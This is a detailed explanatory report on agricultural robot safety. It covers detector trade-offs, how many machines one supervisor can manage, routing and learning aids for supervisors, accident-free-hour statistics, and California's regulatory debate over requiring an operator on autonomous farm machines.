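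The arrangement had some sensible protections. Each robot weighed about 50 kilograms and had an emergency-stop button, and the pickers worked with an empty furrow between them. At 1.2 m/s, a robot of that weight has 36 joules of kinetic energy, while the two-tonne Grillon has 1,440. But Peng left safe reactions to unexpected human behaviour for future work, and suggested adding cameras to help the robots track what pickers were doing. Safety in the trial therefore depended more on the layout and the small, slow machines than on detecting people.

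The two-day trial measured efficiency, not injury risk. The crew filled 65 trays while working with the robots. Even if the robots had carried every tray without hurting anyone, an injury rate of one in 22 trips would still be statistically possible. The true rate is surely much lower, but the trial was too short to show that, and records of injuries from farm robots are scarce.

It also did not measure whether the pickers felt safe. Growers and pickers accepted the spacing between workers, but people can accept an arrangement that makes them nervous, especially at work. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) measured this feeling directly in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*. They had ten factory workers stand still while a large automated vehicle drove around them, and squeeze a trigger when they felt threatened. The workers did so in 75% of the closest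 passes and 20% of the widest, although even the closest kept the minimum permitted distance. They preferred a clearance of 1.5 to 2 metres.

A study of ten people in a factory can't determine the right distance for a strawberry field. But it shows that a machine can feel threatening while staying within its safety limits. It is more dangerous when a picker feels safe near a robot that can't detect them, which may happen if the robot is quiet and slow. A future strawberry trial could record near misses and the pickers' ratings alongside the number of trays, to show whether any time saved made the work less safe.

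### False stops and missed people

A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but stops the machine unnecessarily more often. In orchard tests by Pezzementi and colleagues, a detector could raise 30 false alarms an hour even at the least sensitive setting. If each alarm stopped the machine for 20 seconds, the machine would stand still for ten minutes of every hour. If a person stepped into its path once in 1,000 hours, it would make about 30,000 false stops for every necessary one.

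The researchers expected designers to filter out many of these alarms. But waiting to confirm an alarm lengthens the stopping distance, as it does for the corn robots. Waiting for two more images from the researchers' camera, which takes 7.5 a second, would add 0.32 metres to Grillon's stopping distance at top speed, an increase of half.

Farmers may respond to false stops by switching the detector off, though these studies didn't observe anyone doing so. Suppose a sensitive detector misses 1% of people, and a farmer tired of false stops turns it off for a tenth of the machine's working hours. The machine then misses about 11% of people overall. A less sensitive detector that misses 5% would be safer if she left it on. The sensitive detector would miss an even larger share if she turned it off at harvest, when the machine is most in demand and the field is full of pickers.

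Manufacturers can make a similar choice when they design the machine. Placing Grillon's scanner above the leaves avoids constant false stops, but it also means the laser never detects anything below 80 centimetres. A farmer who sees the rover working smoothly might never realise this.

Training data can also shift the balance between false alarms and missed people. Bell trained a detector on street photographs of people, and it sometimes mistook kiwifruit trunks for people. Adding orchard photographs without people seemed to eliminate the false alarms, but the detector then missed many real people. Bell suggested it had learned that orchards don't generally contain people. A buyer who counted only unnecessary stops would have thought the detector had improved.

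Some false alarms can be removed without switching to a detector that misses more people. One of Bell's laser detectors missed 77 people and raised 101 false alarms, while another missed 126 people and raised only 11. A rubbish bin that wasn't in the first detector's training data caused 94% of its false alarms. Teaching that detector to recognise the bin, or moving the bin, might remove most of its false alarms without the second detector's 49 extra misses.

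A machine can also respond to weak evidence by slowing down instead of stopping. At 0.5 m/s, Grillon needs only 0.22 metres to stop with its slower detector, and it gets more images of anything ahead before reaching it. Slowing from 1.2 to 0.5 m/s for five seconds loses about three seconds of work, ignoring braking and accelerating time. Even 30 false alarms an hour would then waste only a minute and a half, which gives the farmer much less reason to use the switch.

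## Studies of one person supervising many robots

A machine that stops unnecessarily may need someone to check and restart it. One person can do this for several machines if each needs attention only occasionally. Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines that person can handle.

### Calculating fan-out

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate fan-out from two times. The *neglect time*, NT, is how long a robot can run unaided before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The *interaction time*, IT, is how long a person then spends getting it back to normal. The fan-out is

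FO = NT / IT + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots she can help while the first one runs unaided, and the 1 counts the first robot.

If a weeding robot needs five minutes of help after every two hours of work, the ratio of working time to help time is 120/5, or 24, and the fan-out is 25. The corn robot in *LeCropFollow* drove for about 16 seconds between collisions. If someone takes a minute to put it back in the row, its fan-out is 16/60 + 1, or 1.27, so one person could supervise only one robot. Even with that person's full attention, the robot would drive for only 16 seconds of every 76.

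The formula gives an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run unaided long enough for the person to help the others. The weeder and the corn robot together fail this test because the weeder needs five minutes of help and the corn robot can run unaided for only 16 seconds.

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep active at once, depends on the ground as well as the robot. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, where each person had 18 robots. When the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles, each person kept an average of 9.1 active at an obstacle density of 22% and 5.1 at 35%. A maker who measures fan-out in a clean, flat field should therefore expect a lower figure in a weedy one.

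Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it reached its goal or got stuck. This method overestimated how long people left robots alone, because users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. A farmer who has already lost crops to a robot would probably step in early too.

### Why the average misleads

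With 25 weeding robots, the supervisor has 125 minutes of work in every 125 minutes. She can keep up only if the robots need help strictly in turn. If the times between requests and the lengths of her visits vary randomly (following exponential distributions), standard queueing theory gives these results:

| Robots | Share of time she is busy | Robots working, on average | Average wait for help |
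|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 9.4 | 3 minutes |
| 17 | 65% | 15.5 | 7 minutes |
| 25 | 88% | 21.0 | 18 minutes |

Increasing the number of robots from 17 to 25 adds only 5.5 working robots and more than doubles the wait for the original 17. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. On that basis, 17 is a more sensible limit than 25.

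The table also assumes that the supervisor notices every stopped robot immediately. Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time, WT, for robots in the queue and for robots whose problems she hasn't noticed:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each weeding robot waits five minutes on average before she starts helping, the fan-out falls from 25 to 13. This correction is rough because it treats her as occupied while a robot waits, when she could be helping another one. In an experiment where one person supervised four simulated aircraft, including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what the aircraft were doing and didn't notice problems. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated version where the operator managed only by exception.

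Some recent estimates still rely on averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent rescuing a single robot during training on four tasks, then multiplied by ten to estimate the workload for ten robots. On the most demanding task, the person helped for 42 of the 1,365 seconds the robot ran, which gives a workload of 30.8%. The paper notes that this was not a multi-robot experiment and that such an average does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long robots may wait for help.

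### Up to fifteen simulated drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared a fan-out estimate with what people could keep track of. Six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset that showed the drones above a miniature city. The team estimated a fan-out of 10.6 from trial sessions. Each pilot then worked for seven minutes with each of three fleet sizes. Three times per session, the team paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

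| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Inspection points per drone | Inspection points, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | 482 |

At ten drones, just below the estimated fan-out, the pilots had lost much of their awareness of individual drones, but each drone did almost as much work as in a smaller fleet. A farmer who measured only hectares covered would therefore think the larger fleet was going well and miss the loss of awareness.

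The drop in work per drone at 15 drones may be partly due to the fleet running out of work, and not only to the pilots, since it had covered about 90% of the buildings' 532 inspection points. Olsen and Wood had the same problem in their mazes and called it task saturation. The awareness scores come from only six people, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.61 means little, but the fall from 0.86 is large.

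Xu and colleagues call 10.6 drones an upper limit and consider five to ten more realistic. One pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

### When every machine stops at once

Fan-out calculations usually treat each robot's problems as independent. Outdoors, rain on the cameras, a dust cloud or a failed radio mast can stop the whole fleet at once. If the EU rules do require machines to stop when they lose contact with their supervisor, one broken radio link could force them all to stop.

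If rain stops all 25 weeding robots and each needs five minutes of attention, the last one waits two hours. If the supervisor also has to walk 300 metres to each robot, at 1.4 m/s, the last one waits about three and a half hours. Even in dry weather, walking that far for every problem would reduce the fan-out from 25 to 15.

In 100 hours of work, the 25 robots would make about 1,200 ordinary requests for help. One storm adds 25, which raises the average by only 2%. A grower who plans her staffing from the total number of requests would therefore be badly prepared for the afternoon of the storm, when she needs more people.

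Robots that can detect when the rain has stopped could restart themselves, which would remove most of the queue. Restarting the whole fleet with a single command would also be quick, but the EU rules would require the supervisor to be able to see each machine's working area first. After a dust storm, someone might still have to clean 25 lenses by hand.

### Audio alerts for farm robots

A supervisor with other work to do can't watch a screen all day. Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, tested whether sound helps such supervisors. They had 13 people from a university solve word-search puzzles while sitting in front of a screen that showed five simulated robots in a field.

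Each run lasted about eight minutes and included 15 failures, five each of three kinds. When a robot hit the crop row, the participant had to tell it to "reverse and retry". When an obstacle left enough room to pass, the right command was "navigate around". If the robot couldn't continue without physical help, the participant said "sending human", and the simulated robot soon started moving again.

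Every participant tried four versions. One identified the robot with a short sound, such as a siren for the red robot or a taxi horn for the yellow one. Another used brief phrases such as "Error at red", and a third used full sentences. The fourth had no sound, so participants had to keep looking up from the puzzle.

| Alert | Ease of fixing errors (1 to 7) | Feeling overwhelmed (1 to 7) | Puzzle words found per minute |
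|---|---|---|---|
| Brief phrases | 6.54 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Full sentences | 5.85 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| Short sounds | 5.54 | 2.62 | 1.49 |
| No sound | 3.85 | 4.62 | 1.44 |

People's clear preference for brief phrases was statistically significant. The differences in puzzle words were not significant (p = 0.78), so the study doesn't support the claim in its introduction that audio makes operators more productive. Kamboj and colleagues suggest that the small sample and speech-recognition errors may have hidden a real effect. Several participants had to repeat commands, a problem that would be worse in the cab of a running tractor.

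The participants dealt with a failure about every 32 seconds. The study is therefore a good test of a very busy control room, but it can't show whether a siren would get a farmer's attention after three quiet hours.

### Choosing whom to help when help means walking

In the audio study, a spoken command took the same effort wherever the robot was. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) covers the harder case in which a person has to travel to the robot, for example to clear a fallen plant from its path. Visiting one robot then changes how far the person is from all the others.

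In one simulated farm, each robot drives up and down its share of the rows. Every square of ground has some probability of stopping a robot, which is higher in difficult patches. The supervisor moves one square at a time and can change rows only in the open space around the crop.

The planning software gives each stopped robot a reward, which is the extra distance it can expect to travel if the supervisor helps it. Leaving aside some refinements, the value of a route is

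value = (sum of rewards) − μ × (walking time)

where μ expresses how expensive the supervisor's time is compared with the robots' progress. The software finds the route with the highest value, sends the supervisor towards the first robot on it, and recalculates at the next time step. It also favours robots that are furthest behind, because the job isn't finished until the last one is.

Ji and colleagues compared this planner with four simpler rules. These are the average times to finish the field with six robots, in simulation steps, where higher autonomy means that robots get stuck less often:

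| Rule for choosing the next robot | Low autonomy | Medium autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate value | 1190.3 | 1036.1 | 760.4 |
| Furthest from finishing | 1010.4 | 868.7 | 666.2 |
| Reward discounted by walking time (Gittins index) | 967.0 | 817.8 | 659.9 |
| Nearest stopped robot | 929.3 | 825.5 | 661.8 |
| Route planner | 905.6 | 788.3 | 626.2 |

The planner was fastest throughout, but it beat the nearest-robot rule by only 2.6% at low autonomy and 5.4% at high autonomy. A farmer can follow the nearest-robot rule with a map and no software. The planner also used the exact probability of failure in every square. On a farm, it would have to use estimates, perhaps from a drone survey of the weeds, so its advantage could be smaller.

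At low autonomy, the planner had the simulated supervisor out of the control centre for 892.9 of the 905.6 steps, or 99% of the time. At high autonomy, she was still out 96% of the time. Supervising six robots therefore took nearly all of her time. The simulated supervisor never got tired, but people's performance suffers at a workload of 70%, far below hers.

Adding robots also brought diminishing returns. At low autonomy, increasing the number of robots from four to nine (125%) reduced the finishing time from 1042.6 to 815.6 steps (22%). The simulation generates each robot's failures independently and doesn't include weather, so the supervisor never has to go out to a field where every robot has stopped.

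### Learning a person's choices

A supervisor who can take over robots remotely doesn't have to walk to them, but she still has to decide which one needs her most. In *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019), software learned to make this decision from a person's choices while she managed four robots, then made it for her when she had twelve.

The software gives each robot a score φ based on its current state, and assumes that the probability that she picks robot i is

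P(i) = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the robots. If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, she picks the first about 61% of the time and the second about 22%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit her actual choices.

The comparison between robots matters because a simpler method treats every robot the supervisor didn't pick as one that didn't need help, although she may have been busy with a worse case. In simulation, the comparative method agreed with the correct choice 79% of the time, and the simpler method 32%.

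Twelve participants then guided robots through a video-game maze with hazards. They did significantly better when the software chose which of the 12 robots they controlled. In a pilot study, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, but people found this confusing and preferred to be switched automatically. Swamy and colleagues also tried the method with three small real robots, with a researcher as the supervisor. This test shows that the software can run on real machines, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work for a farmer supervising 12 robots.

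The method copies the operator's priorities, including any bad ones. If she never looked at the robot in the far corner while supervising four robots, the software would learn to neglect robots in far corners when she supervises twelve.

### Interventions as training data

Three years later, *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used the interventions to improve the robots as well. When a person takes over a robot remotely, the software records the robot's sensor readings and the person's actions. It adds these pairs to a shared set of examples and retrains the program that all the robots use, so help for one robot can prevent the same problem in the others.

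Their best method prioritizes robots that are stuck, then those that are uncertain what to do, then those at high risk of getting stuck. At the beginning, it leaves stuck robots idle, because an untrained robot would soon get stuck again and the supervisors' time is better spent teaching. The team scored each method by the number of tasks the fleet completed relative to the human time it used. In a test with 100 simulated robots and ten computer programs acting as supervisors, their method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

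The team then had two people supervise four real robot arms that pushed blocks around a table. The same method performed best again, but by a small margin. The team suggests this is partly because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, so the robot learns from inconsistent examples and is uncertain in situations where it doesn't need help. On a farm, one worker might drive round a wet patch on the left and another on the right. A robot that learned from both might ask for help at every wet patch, even though either route would do.

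Hoque and colleagues' scheme would also be hard to use on farms, because it records a training example only when a person drives the robot, not when someone physically resets it. The corn robot's rescues were all physical resets, so even 900 of them per hectare would produce no training examples. To produce any, a person would have to take control before the collision, with only a second or two of warning and perhaps a poor connection.

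### Failures that no robot reports

These systems allocate help among robots whose problems they can detect. In the audio study, the simulation announced every failure. In the walking study, a robot that had not stopped had a reward of zero. *Fleet-DAgger* gives no help to a robot with a priority of zero, even if a person is free. A weeder that hoes out lettuces with high confidence would therefore rank last for help.

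Retraining on interventions doesn't solve this, because the examples come from cases where the software gave a robot priority for help. If a robot never requests help while hoeing lettuces, nobody corrects it, and the fleet never gets an example of what the robot should have done. Requests may fall steadily while the damage stays the same, and a supervisor could easily mistake the drop for progress.

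*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet of robots designed to explore underground with very little human involvement. At the first field event, in a tunnel, the human supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong locations and types for the objects they had found. The robots had sent these reports as results, so a supervisor who waited for them to request help would have missed the errors.

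The supervisor caught them by looking at the robots' output. *Supervision on request* means that a person responds when a machine sends a request, for example by checking a camera after a text message. *Supervision by sampling* means that she also inspects machines that have reported nothing, at random times or places.

Sampling takes time away from requests. Suppose the supervisor of the weeding robots looks at each one for a minute every hour. Each robot's requests take up 4% of her time and the checks another 1.7%, so she can supervise at most 17 robots instead of 25, or 12 if she is to be busy less than 70% of the time. But if a visible fault starts at a random moment, she notices it after half an hour on average, rather than at harvest.

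She would also need to inspect the ground the robot has already covered, because a glance at the camera won't reveal every fault. If a weeder is destroying 5% of the lettuces, checking 20 random plants gives her a 64% chance of finding at least one destroyed plant, and checking 60 gives her a 95% chance. She'd need to compare the results with a strip that the robot hasn't weeded, since slugs destroy lettuces too.

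A supervisor can also use random checks to measure how far to trust the robot's requests. If she finds eight faults and the robot had reported only five of them, it is missing roughly three in eight. Eight faults are too few for a precise figure, but she couldn't get even a rough one from the requests alone. The checks have to be random because if she only looks at the ends of rows, where access is easy, she may never see what happens in the middle.

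### Quiet hours, nights and other work

The audio and drone studies kept people busy for seven or eight minutes at a time, but a farm supervisor may have too little to do. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people in that position also lose track of their machines, because they become bored and complacent, and that they can then take minutes to notice a problem. Better robots could therefore make the supervisor slower to respond to the failures that remain. Xu and colleagues say that prolonged, continuous supervision still needs study.

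A word-search puzzle is also much easier to interrupt than most farm work. Someone who is calving a cow or reversing a loaded trailer can't stop for five minutes to help a robot that has met a fallen branch. A researcher estimating fan-out for someone doing such work would have to add the time needed to finish the task or make it safe, and the time to resume it afterwards.

The usual figures are even less useful for night work. Suppose a farmer runs five of the weeding robots around the clock. By the formula, she is busy only 20% of the time and could supervise another 20. But a robot would need her every 25 minutes on average, and each call would take five minutes, so she would have only about 20 minutes to sleep between calls.

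## The record of working machines and California's dispute over drivers

The experiments on supervision lasted minutes, far less than the weeks of a planting season. In spring 2026, a Kentucky farmer supervised a driverless tractor through a whole season, and a Californian vineyard began a trial of six robots that work at night. California still requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm machines, and the dispute over that rule is largely about how much an accident-free record can prove.

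### A planting season in Kentucky

No-Till Farmer reported that Quint Pottinger, who farms near New Haven, Kentucky, sold two large tractors and two 40-foot planters. He then spent about $200,000 on a 135-horsepower tractor, a 20-foot planter and a kit from the Iowa firm Sabanto that lets the tractor run without a driver.

Morgan describes his routine, which begins at about 5:30 in the morning, when a text message wakes the tractor's computer. By six, Pottinger has checked the cameras and started the machine, which then plants until around midnight. When the tractor finishes one block of land, it sends him camera views and waits for permission to cross into the next field, then waits again for permission to start planting there, according to KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*.

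Pottinger checked the tractor every five minutes at first, then less often as he came to trust its text alerts. Sabanto recommends checking every four hours, timed with fuel or seed refills. At 3.5 mph, a 20-foot planter covers about 8.5 acres an hour, so a fault that triggers no alert could affect 34 acres between checks.

Pottinger has some protection against this because he can also monitor seed depth and spacing remotely. When the planter had trouble with seed depth at 3.5 mph, he slowed it to 2.8 mph. Planting the field took an hour and a half longer, which mattered little because nobody had to sit in the cab. The kit relies heavily on mobile coverage to steer accurately, so he added a satellite internet connection as a backup.

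These are press accounts of a success, and they don't all describe the same thing. In April, *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) reported a plan to plant 90% of the corn and soybeans autonomously on a farm planting 2,000 acres. In September, Morgan reported that Pottinger had planted his entire crop that way. No-Till Farmer gives 850 acres of corn and KET gives 840, which may be compatible with the 2,000 acres because that total includes other crops. But a news story gives less evidence than a log of hours, stops and rescues, and a farmer who tried the same kit and gave up would be much less likely to appear in one. Miller cites an estimate that fewer than 50 US farmers were planting autonomously that spring.

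### Six robots in a vineyard

The vineyard robots have someone much closer to them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six electric machines of about 900 pounds each that work after dark on 200 acres of Bonterra Organic Estates' vines near Hopland. They carry ultraviolet lamps to control mildew, like the strawberry robot whose risks Adam and colleagues modelled. Nobody rides on them, but the county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, said a person in the field controls them.

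Godwin's office doesn't register or inspect such machines, and the Bonterra trial is the only deployment in the county she can identify with confidence. She learns of others through growers, field days and public announcements. If a robot hurt someone in Mendocino County, her office couldn't calculate an injury rate because it has no total of the hours robots have worked there.

### The operator rule

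Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety rules requires self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" when it is moving under its own power. *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) dates the requirement to the mid to late 1970s. Kernazitskas is an engineer on the staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the state's workplace safety rules. A separate agency, Cal/OSHA, enforces them.

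The operator may ride somewhere other than the usual seat if the necessary controls are there. A narrow exception lets an operator walk beside a machine that follows a furrow. The operator must have a good view of the machine's path and of any workers nearby, stay within 10 feet of the controls and be able to use them without climbing. The machine may not exceed 2 mph. Pottinger's tractor would not meet the speed or distance limits.

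Agri-Pulse reports that the rule aimed to prevent tractors from rolling over and drivers from jumping off them. A driverless tractor eliminates both dangers to the driver, but it also removes the person best placed to notice a worker lying in front of the wheels.

The rule may not apply in an empty field. Godwin understands that Cal/OSHA has no jurisdiction over a field with no employees in it, because it is not a "place of employment". She considers the night work at Bonterra consistent with this, but The Mendocino Voice notes that Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed her reading. If the person controlling the robots is an employee, the field isn't strictly empty. Agri-Pulse describes a Cal/OSHA memo with a slightly different test, which allows driverless machines to work if no workers are in the zone of danger. Operating the robots with an employee well away from the lamps might meet that test but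 not Godwin's.

### Two petitions and a trial permit

In late 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) petitioned to allow driverless machines wherever farmers used them according to the manufacturer's instructions. *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019) is Cal/OSHA's response. Berg had asked the association for a set of manufacturer's instructions, a list of places where such machines were in commercial use, and injury data. The association replied that none of this existed and that no machine yet complied with the international safety standard ISO 18497.

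Berg also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis. Vougioukas doubted that the sensors of the time would reliably protect someone who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree, and thought a human driver should ride along. The Board denied the petition in May 2019. Berg had invited the manufacturers to reapply with data that "conclusively demonstrates" safety, a demand that no new machine could meet before many people had used it.

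Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, submitted the second petition in December 2021. It proposed two stages of testing. In the first, an operator would ride on the tractor for up to 500 hours or a year. In the second, the tractor would work another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board. A remote operator on site would receive an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. A single accident or close call would prevent the tractor from advancing. The tractor would also have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

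Monarch already had a trial permit, officially a temporary experimental variance, which Cal/OSHA granted in August 2021 for up to five years. It covered two employers in Northern California. According to Kernazitskas, the tractor sounded and flashed an alert when a worker was 16 to 33 feet away, slowed at 7 to 16 feet and stopped inside 7 feet.

Kernazitskas recommended that a committee consider changing the rule. Cal/OSHA recommended denial because there were too few data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board sided with Cal/OSHA by 4 votes to 3 in June 2022, as Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reported. In its decision, the Board called rulemaking premature until the trial was complete. The state's decision therefore came to depend on a trial under one company's permit at two sites.

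### Cal/OSHA changes its view

In an August 2024 memo, Cal/OSHA withdrew its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles and proposed starting with machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that travel at less than 2 mph. In the California Department of Industrial Relations' transcript of a Board meeting that November, Berg explained that small machines produce a lot of data on detection because they work close to people, and that they are much less likely to kill anyone.

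The physics supports him, since a 500-pound machine at 2 mph has only about 6% of the kinetic energy of the two-tonne Grillon rover at its top speed. But the limit is very tight, and Bonterra's robots weigh nearly twice as much as it allows. AEM's representative doubted that any machine the Board members had seen on a tour the previous month would qualify. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* said the conditions would likely be impossible to meet.

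Board member Nola Kennedy suggested limiting the first rules by whether people are in the field, rather than by weight. She had mostly seen machines for spraying and tillage, which don't need a crew alongside. Another member, David Harrison, preferred the small machines because he didn't want employees put at risk to gather data. The Board left the scope open and created an advisory committee.

The committee had 26 members, according to Agri-Pulse, and met three times in 2025. Staff then set out four options:

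| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Small machines | Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines among workers |
| Staged testing | Require a safety driver or nearby observer during tests, loosely following California's rules for driverless cars |
| Prior approval | Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before sale, and makers to report accidents and near misses promptly |
| No new rule | Rely on existing permits |

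Accounts of what happened next differ. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) states that on 20 November 2025 the Board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and told the committee to find a faster solution. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *November 2025 Agenda* (2025) lists the item only as an update among the reports, and the Board's chair, Joe Alioto, described the staff report as purely informational. AEM's "reset" may therefore have been a smaller change than the word suggests.

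As of 31 August 2026, the state had not begun formal rulemaking, and the 1970s rule remained in force. The Mendocino Voice checked every Board agenda from January to August and found no item on autonomous equipment. Staff had drafted regulatory options, but the newspaper had received no reply to its request for them.

### What growers and manufacturers want

The best argument for removing the driver is that the driver is often the person who gets hurt. In its petition, Monarch attributes about a third of farm deaths each year to tractor accidents. If a tractor has no driver, no one can fall from the seat or die in it when the tractor rolls over. Kernazitskas adds that removing workers from noise, heat and chemicals altogether protects them most effectively, and that mowing and spraying usually involve only the operator.

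Spraying is the clearest case for driverless machines. Alioto pointed out that growers already have to clear the neighbouring fields, so the driver is the only person exposed. Berg agreed that pesticide work would be a good place to start. Removing the driver protects that person without endangering a crew, although a passer-by could still wander in.

Growers also object that the rule is inconsistent. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told the Board that similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides, because the rule covers only agriculture. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower, said that autonomous tractors had made his employees' work easier and that the employees loved the equipment. They might have given a different account to someone other than their employer, but relief from a long day on a vibrating tractor is a real benefit.

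### What worker representatives fear

Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation gave the strongest argument on the other side. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022) records her main worry, that a tractor would fail to detect a worker who had fallen in front of it. She argued that a large tractor alone in a Midwestern wheat field is very different from one among people picking grapes. She later added that mud, dust and branches can disable sensors and that gaps in rural phone coverage can interrupt remote control. The orchard tests by Pezzementi and colleagues support her concern, because even the best detector did badly on people who were lying down or mostly hidden.

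Other worries don't depend on a collision. Katten and Berg both feared that robots would set the pace of work, as they have in warehouses, and that this would cause heat illness and strain injuries. Agri-Pulse reported that unions were also concerned about hackers, broken sensors and eight tractors stopping at once. Most fan-out calculations leave out simultaneous failures of this last kind.

The effect on jobs is harder to assess. Monarch's chief executive told the Board that no grower had mentioned replacing workers, and that growers wanted drivers to watch the tractor instead of sitting in it. But one person who watches several tractors replaces several drivers. Pottinger used to plant with two tractors, each working six to eight hours a day for about 23 days. Nobody on his farm now does those roughly 280 to 370 hours of driving. Kentucky's agriculture commissioner told KET that such machines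 fill vacancies rather than eliminate jobs. That may be true where farmers can't find drivers, but it doesn't help a driver who had the work. The Board's mission is workplace safety, so it has no obvious way to weigh lost wages against prevented rollovers.

Both safety arguments can be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two drivers and one picker on foot are seriously injured in every 100,000 hours of ordinary tractor work, and that removing the drivers doubles the risk to pickers. Total injuries would fall from three to two, but both would be to pickers. They would reasonably object even if a regulator who looked only at the total approved the change.

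A human driver doesn't guarantee workers' safety either. Berg visited a mushroom farm that was testing proximity alarms because a large vehicle with a human driver had been involved in a worker's death in 2018. Autonomous machines should therefore be compared with real drivers, who get tired and look away.

### What 1,300 clean hours can show

At the 2022 meeting, Monarch's Jake Winters reported more than 1,300 hours in autonomous modes with no accidents, injuries or close calls. He asked the Board how much data it needed.

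If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is

P(0) = exp(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the accident rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T, which for 1,300 hours is about 0.0023 accidents per hour, or one per 430 hours. Winters equated 1,300 hours with about two and a half years of use, or about 520 hours a year per tractor. His record was therefore statistically compatible with more than one accident per tractor per year.

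The same formula applies to other records, provided they really are free of accidents:

| Record | Clean hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pottinger's 2,000 acres, at 3.5 mph | About 240 | One accident per 80 hours |
| One 500-hour stage of Monarch's proposal | 500 | One per 167 hours |
| Monarch's reported total | 1,300 | One per 430 hours |
| Total that AEM cited for Blue White Robotics | 10,000 | One per 3,300 hours |
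| Hours needed to show fewer than one per 100,000 | 300,000 | One per 100,000 hours |

One hundred tractors, each working 520 hours a year, would take almost six years to accumulate 300,000 hours. One accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

The true rate could be far below the upper bound. Monarch's record gives no sign that its tractor was dangerous, but it is also weak evidence that the tractor was safe. Suppose that tractors with drivers have one serious accident per 100,000 hours and that a driverless model is ten times as dangerous. The driverless model would still have an 88% chance of completing 1,300 hours without a serious accident, compared with 99% for the ordinary tractors. If someone initially thought the new tractor was equally likely to be as safe as the old one or ten times as dangerous, this record should raise their probability that it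 was as safe from 50% to only about 53%.

Monarch's proposed stages would have been a weak test of safety for the same reason. A tractor that averaged one accident per 1,000 hours would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 hours without one.

Winters also reported that the tractors had identified 131,758 people nearby. That is about 100 an hour, so the count probably includes the same workers many times. It leaves out anyone the tractors failed to detect, and a tractor that passed close to a worker without detecting her might record no close call. To measure the miss rate, someone would have to watch the field independently or place mannequins in known positions.

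The permit's data may have had other faults. Harrison told the 2024 meeting that the information collected under it was inaccurate for many reasons, which he did not go into. Precision Farming Dealer identifies him as an officer of a union that opposed the petition, and Monarch had an obvious interest in a good result, so an independent audit would have been more reliable than either party's account.

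### Why supervised hours may not predict unsupervised ones

When a person supervises a machine, its safety record reflects the performance of both. Suppose that once every 500 hours, on average, a tractor drives towards someone it has failed to detect, and a supervisor prevents nine out of ten of these collisions. The tractor then has an accident every 5,000 hours on average, and a 77% chance of working 1,300 hours without one. Without the supervisor, that chance falls to 7%.

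Winters didn't break down Monarch's hours by whether someone was on the tractor, nearby or absent. Even the second stage of the company's proposal kept a remote operator on site, so a tractor could have passed both stages without working unsupervised. A log of every takeover would provide information that accident counts leave out, because engineers could replay each takeover and work out whether the tractor would have stopped by itself.

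Supervisors also change how closely they watch a machine. In his first days with the tractor, Pottinger checked it every five minutes, but later he left it to work. Operating hours from the first period are weak evidence about the second, even on the same farm with the same machine. In a trial, engineers may also clean the sensors more often than a busy farmer would, and workers who know about the trial may keep further away from the machine.

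How often people are near a machine matters as much as how many hours it runs. If a machine works 10,000 hours without an accident but anyone is close to it for only 1% of them, just 100 hours test whether it avoids people. The upper bound on its accident rate around people is then one per 33 hours. The other 9,900 hours can still reveal faults in steering or braking, or a failure to stay inside the field.

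### The evidence impasse

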